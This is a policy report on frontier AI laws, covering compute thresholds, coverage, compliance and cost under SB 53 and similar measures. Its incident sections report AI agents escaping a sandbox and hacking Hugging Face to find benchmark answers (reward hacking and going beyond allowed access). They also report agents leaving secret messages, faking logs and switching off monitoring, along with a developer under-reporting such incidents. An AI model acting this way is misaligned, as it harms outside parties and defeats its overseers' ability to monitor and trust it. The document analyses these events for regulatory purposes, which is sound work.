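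This arrangement protects companies from officials who might extend the law on their own, and it leaves the decision with people voters can remove, but it is slow. The department stopped accepting comments on 1 June 2026 for a report due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026 a state register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report as filed. If the legislature acted on the first recommendations during 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, nineteen months after the comments closed. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly 6 in that time. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 17. The legislature might also do nothing, since the Act doesn't require it to vote on the recommendations.

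New York's office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, which should be quicker than amending the statute. But an agency can usually fill in only what a statute leaves open, and the RAISE Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The office could probably decide how developers should count their compute. It would need clear authority from the legislature to change the threshold, and a developer newly covered by a lower one would have a strong reason to challenge it in court.

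The European Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, which makes amendments to details of a law without a new vote to pass them. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can each block the change by objecting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that proposes ways to pause AI development, cites the Commission's power as an example of what regulators need. Article 51 ties changes to the threshold to the state of the art, so the European threshold also tends to follow the leading models.

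The Commission's power protects against neglect better than California's arrangement does, and it allows the threshold to be raised or lowered. It also leaves companies less certain whether the rules will cover them. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24, for example, would bring in DeepSeek-V3. And because officials can use the power quickly, companies and governments will lobby them over whether to use it.

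The FRONTIER Act limits its official much more tightly. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but has no power to lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with reasons. An increase can't take effect until 180 days after publication.

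Only Congress can extend the law to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That addresses David Sacks's fear that a federal threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, at least for start-ups that stay below that number. Cheaper computing could still push them above it, but the Under Secretary could then raise the threshold.

The restriction fits badly with the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary match the thresholds to catastrophic risk and take advances in efficiency into account. Better methods make smaller models more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only decline to raise it. The 180-day wait is also odd, because such delays usually give companies time to prepare for new duties, while this one would only postpone their relief from existing duties.

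The bigger risk is raising the threshold too far. An Under Secretary who wanted to please the industry could set it at 10^29, which no known model has come near. A court could review the increase against the instructions and the published reasons, but only if someone with a right to sue brought the case. A later Under Secretary might be able to return the threshold to 10^26, since agencies can normally repeal their own rules, but the bill doesn't address this.

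If Congress passed the bill in this form, raising the federal threshold could also influence California, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of SB 53. A federal official's decision could then lead to both laws being narrowed, though the California legislature would still have to vote to change SB 53.

Better evidence would help under any of these arrangements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests recalibrating the compute threshold over time by testing models' abilities. Each year, a regulator could test the most capable models just below its own threshold (10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California). If one of them had the abilities that made larger models worrying in 2026, the threshold would be too high, however fast efficiency had actually improved. The Commission could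 then lower its threshold or designate the model. California's department could recommend a lower threshold to the legislature, but the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law.

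## Checking whether the law covers the right developers at a fair cost

A regulator can learn whether its compute threshold is too high by testing models just below it. Judging the whole law also requires finding out which developers it covers, whether they comply, whether its definitions fit the incidents that occur, and what it costs. SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the longest record of the American frontier laws. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

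*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, offers a measure of success. Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report's writers see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it should produce evidence for later laws. On that view, the law is working if the state now knows things about frontier AI that it would not otherwise have known. (Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.)

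### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, so an outsider has to compile a list of the developers it covers. They can start with those that have published safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all done so before the law took effect. Each has annual revenue far above $500 million, counting its affiliates, so each is a large frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

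But a company can publish a framework voluntarily, and a company without one may be below the threshold. If a laboratory releases one of the world's ten best models and publishes no framework, it may be breaking the law or not covered by it, and only someone with its training records can tell which.

Finding developers that the law misses requires starting with capable or worrying models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold, although a US government testing centre had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only moderate evidence that the law covers too few developers, because weak safeguards matter most when a model can do something catastrophic, and the hijacking tests did not measure that.

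New York should have a better list, because large developers must file disclosure statements with the state. In Europe, the Commission publishes the names of companies that have signed the Code of Practice. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, and some signatories have no model large enough to pose systemic risk. The signatures therefore show how companies plan to comply, but the Commission's list of models with systemic risk is a better guide to which companies the rules cover.

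### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Developers' frameworks are easy to find, but a reader can check only that they address each subject, not whether they do so well enough. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework that Anthropic published for SB 53 in December 2025 covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI models, and loss of control. In its framework, OpenAI promises special safeguards to keep models with high cyber risk from deceiving people or hiding their abilities.

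Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group claimed that the company had released it without the safeguards its own framework required for such models. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability its tests had not found in this one.

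The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own duties. Judges often read an unclear contract clause against the party that drafted it, which would help the state. But when a law imposes penalties, they often resolve doubts in favor of the accused, which would help OpenAI. No court seems to have decided which approach applies to a safety framework. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and there seems to be no public record of any.

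### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face attack

The attack of July 2026 is a better test of the law's definitions than a hypothetical case. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol along with an unreleased model and perhaps others on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at exploiting software flaws. It had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks for the test, according to its disclosure, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Agents running on these models escaped their *sandbox*, a sealed environment for running risky software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

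IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's investigation, which recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The investigators believe an agent guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark and searched for them instead of solving the assigned problem. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

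To treat this as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, officials would first have to establish that at least one of the models involved was a frontier model. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, but a model this capable very probably exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Act, as published on Counsel Stack, then lists four ways an incident can qualify.

The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The agents took datasets rather than weights, and nobody has reported an injury, so the attack meets neither condition.

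The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct was of the kind covered, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the threshold of fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The third is loss of control. The Act counts it only if it causes "death or bodily injury", even though the term itself seems to describe what happened. An agent could escape, break into a hundred companies and stay at large for a month without meeting this test if nobody was hurt.

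The remaining possibility is deception, which counts only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

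Faking logs is deceptive, and it could well subvert monitoring. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. The last element is the hardest to meet because the Act gives no baseline for the increase in risk. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented", and that agents able to hide an attack on one company might hide a worse attack on another. OpenAI could answer that taking five datasets of test questions shows little about mass casualties. LawAI rules out the first three categories and thinks the attack may satisfy some elements of the fourth, but probably not all.

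State officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR published its findings about the agents' messages and logs sixteen days later. The findings are relevant mainly to the fourth category, so the office had reason to reconsider, even if it would have reached the same conclusion.

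### What the public and the state found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* confirms that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Even if the law had applied and its fifteen-day reporting period had started with OpenAI's announcement, the report would not have been due until 5 August, so the two companies informed the public sooner than the law would have required.

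The Act's narrow definition mattered more for incidents that had no outside victim to publicise them. OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by mid-November, according to the state's complaint. The state found out about dozens of incidents through an investigation that might never have started if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder. The figure of 80 doesn't mean that there were 80 successful attacks, as IBTimes UK notes.

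The summaries of internal risks that large developers send the state come close to covering these incidents, but they describe risks the developer has assessed and need not list every time an agent escaped. They are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

The office also reports on incidents to the governor and legislature. The Act's reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, bars these reports from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. These limits are sensible, but they may leave the public with little more than a count. Even if the count for 2026 is zero, there may have been incidents that the definition excludes.

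### Other definitions applied to the same events

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives also has four categories, but it counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so the attack would almost certainly have been reportable. The bill requires that a model be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". It would have been hard for OpenAI to argue that its unreleased model did not yet meet this requirement, because the model had just broken into another company over the internet.

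The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and experts disagree about the phrase. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the July attack as "rogue" or a "loss of human control". She thinks these terms mistake a badly designed reward, on a task the models had been told to do, for autonomy. Her point about causes is reasonable, but a reporting duty exists so that officials learn when a developer's barriers fail, and in July they failed, whatever the reason. A definition such as "a model acts outside the systems its developer authorised it to use" would avoid the argument.

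A broad definition can also produce too many reports. If all 80 of OpenAI's incidents were reportable and each report took 40 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, the company would spend $640,000. OpenAI can easily afford that, but the office reading the reports might struggle to pick out the important ones. A legislature could ask for immediate reports when a model reaches someone else's systems and a quarterly list of other incidents.

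In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal controls.

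Two later events at OpenAI help show what each definition covers. On 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. The state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

| Event | Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Critical safety incident under FRONTIER Act | "Serious incident" in OpenAI's proposal |
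|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Agent escapes and uses an outside chatbot | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Agents switch off monitoring inside OpenAI | Possibly, if deceptive and dangerous enough | Probably | No |

OpenAI's wording covers the well-known attack but would miss the third event. That event may be the most worrying, because a developer that can't monitor its agents may not notice the next escape. The quoted proposal also calls for monitoring but does not mention telling the state.

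*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener now thinks settling for SB 53 was a mistake. Under SB 1047, a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, would have counted as an incident if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. That definition probably covers the July attack because it doesn't require an injury, though lawyers could have argued over "demonstrably" much as they can over "materially increased".

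New York still has time to act before its law takes effect. Its new office cannot remove an injury requirement from the statute, but if it can make rules defining "materially increased" risk, it could use the July attack as an example and tell developers whether to report similar attacks. In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches may have applied, but it is unclear whether OpenAI notified the Commission.

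### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California eventually acted under older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He uses the vocabulary of responsible AI in the complaint, writing that developers must build models "safely, transparently, responsibly, and in accordance with law".

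California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who saw one, but the court order probably matters more.

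OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the leading labs have found. He pointed to the company's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) supports part of this, reporting that Anthropic and Meta also found their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. But similar failures elsewhere do not show that OpenAI took enough care, and Bonta alleges that it missed or ignored warning signs before the attack. No court has tested his allegations.

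The news reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53, although some of the accusations resemble conduct that the Act forbids. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about safety and discouraged employees from speaking up. He also alleges that its models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This allegation is close to the Act's fourth category of incident and is in some tension with the Office of Emergency Services' view that nothing was reportable.

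People who fear over-regulation can fairly argue that the suit shows general law working without a special AI statute, since the state needed no compute threshold or definition of catastrophe to take OpenAI to court. However, the state sued four months after the attack, and Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that it still didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If OpenAI had been under a duty to report incidents, the state would have had some of those answers much earlier.

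### What compliance costs

Officials usually estimate the cost of a law by listing each task it creates, multiplying the hours by a wage, and subtracting whatever companies would have done anyway. For a given company,

added cost = hours × hourly wage × (1 − share of the work already done)

Suppose a developer spends 2,000 hours a year writing and maintaining the framework SB 53 requires, 150 hours on each of four release reports, and 100 hours on each of four summaries of internal risks. That is 3,000 hours, or $600,000 at $200 an hour. If the developer would have done 70% of this work without the law, the added cost is $180,000, about 0.05% of the price of a $330 million training run. These hours are guesses, but even if the true figures were ten times as high, the added cost would be only about 0.5% of the price of that run.

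There is one official estimate for a similar duty. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. It expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $67,000 at the same wage. The rule would not have required companies to write safety frameworks, and it never took effect, so nobody could compare the estimate with actual costs.

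European estimates are higher but concern different duties. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, examined the rules for high-risk systems, and the Commission's impact assessment put compliance costs at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. A company with no quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That burdens a small firm much more than a large one, because the cost isn't lower for smaller firms.

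The Center for Data Innovation used the study's figures to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS objected that the Center had applied the highest compliance cost, about 17% of investment, to AI in general. The high-risk rules would cover perhaps 5% to 15% of systems, and many companies already did some of the required work. If a tenth of AI investment went into high-risk systems, a 17% cost on that tenth would be 1.7% of the total. The tenfold difference in cost therefore came largely from how much AI each side assumed the rules would cover.

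The evidence on small developers under SB 53 is mostly indirect. Few can afford a training run above 10^26 operations, so the Act could cover most of them only under the disputed reading that adds the original model's compute to the total of anyone who fine-tunes it. Even developers the Act doesn't cover may pay for legal advice or have to produce documents for customers who ask. A survey of start-ups could measure both.

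Investment figures can't settle the matter. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which makes it hard to claim that SB 53 has driven investors away. But half of the money involved Anthropic and OpenAI, which can afford the law, and the total doesn't show what other companies would have raised without it. (The newspaper describes the sum both as about 90% of the national total and as three times what every other state raised combined. Three times would be 75%, so the comparison is unreliable anyway.)

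### What the GDPR did to young firms

There is better evidence on the effects of an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations use personal data since May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. The number of EU deals fell by about a quarter relative to the United States, and the fall was larger for newer firms. This comparison assumes that the two markets would have moved together without the GDPR, so an American boom in 2018 would make the law look more harmful than it was.

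Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, so consumers may have lost little when they disappeared. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which would have succeeded. The researchers used a model of the app market to estimate that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any value they placed on better privacy.

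The GDPR also seems to have helped large suppliers at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect, and tended to drop the smaller ones. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

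These results carry over poorly to SB 53. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, including one-person app companies that will never train a frontier model, and it can force a company to redesign its product or give up its main source of income. SB 53 requires documents and incident reports from a handful of developers.

They are more relevant to broad laws, such as the EU's rules for high-risk AI or the state bills that would cover anyone who uses AI in hiring. The work on vendors is still a warning for frontier laws, because small AI companies could lose business to large ones if customers start to prefer suppliers with a published safety framework.

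### Signs that a law covers too much or too little

A legislature can watch for signs of over-regulation before anyone publishes a study. One sign is that companies far below the threshold are paying lawyers to find out whether the law applies to them, which means the definition is too vague. Another is that regulators examine the covered models year after year and find that most can't do anything dangerous. Other signs are that officials receive so many reports of trivial incidents that they stop reading them, or that developers delay a harmless model in one state while releasing it everywhere else. A fall in funding for young AI companies would also be a sign, but only if it were larger than the fall among similar companies in places without the law.

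Under-regulation is harder to see because the law may not require developers to report the incidents that would reveal it. A year with no incident reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that the law's definition of an incident excluded everything that did. Officials can tell the difference by comparing the reports with incidents they learn about from victims, journalists, employees or outside researchers. If those sources keep revealing serious incidents that developers had no duty to report, the definition is too narrow. The July attack is a strong example of such an incident. Lawmakers should also worry if frameworks become vaguer with each revision, if the most capable models come from developers outside the law, or if an attorney general has to rely on a general unfair competition law to act against a frontier developer.
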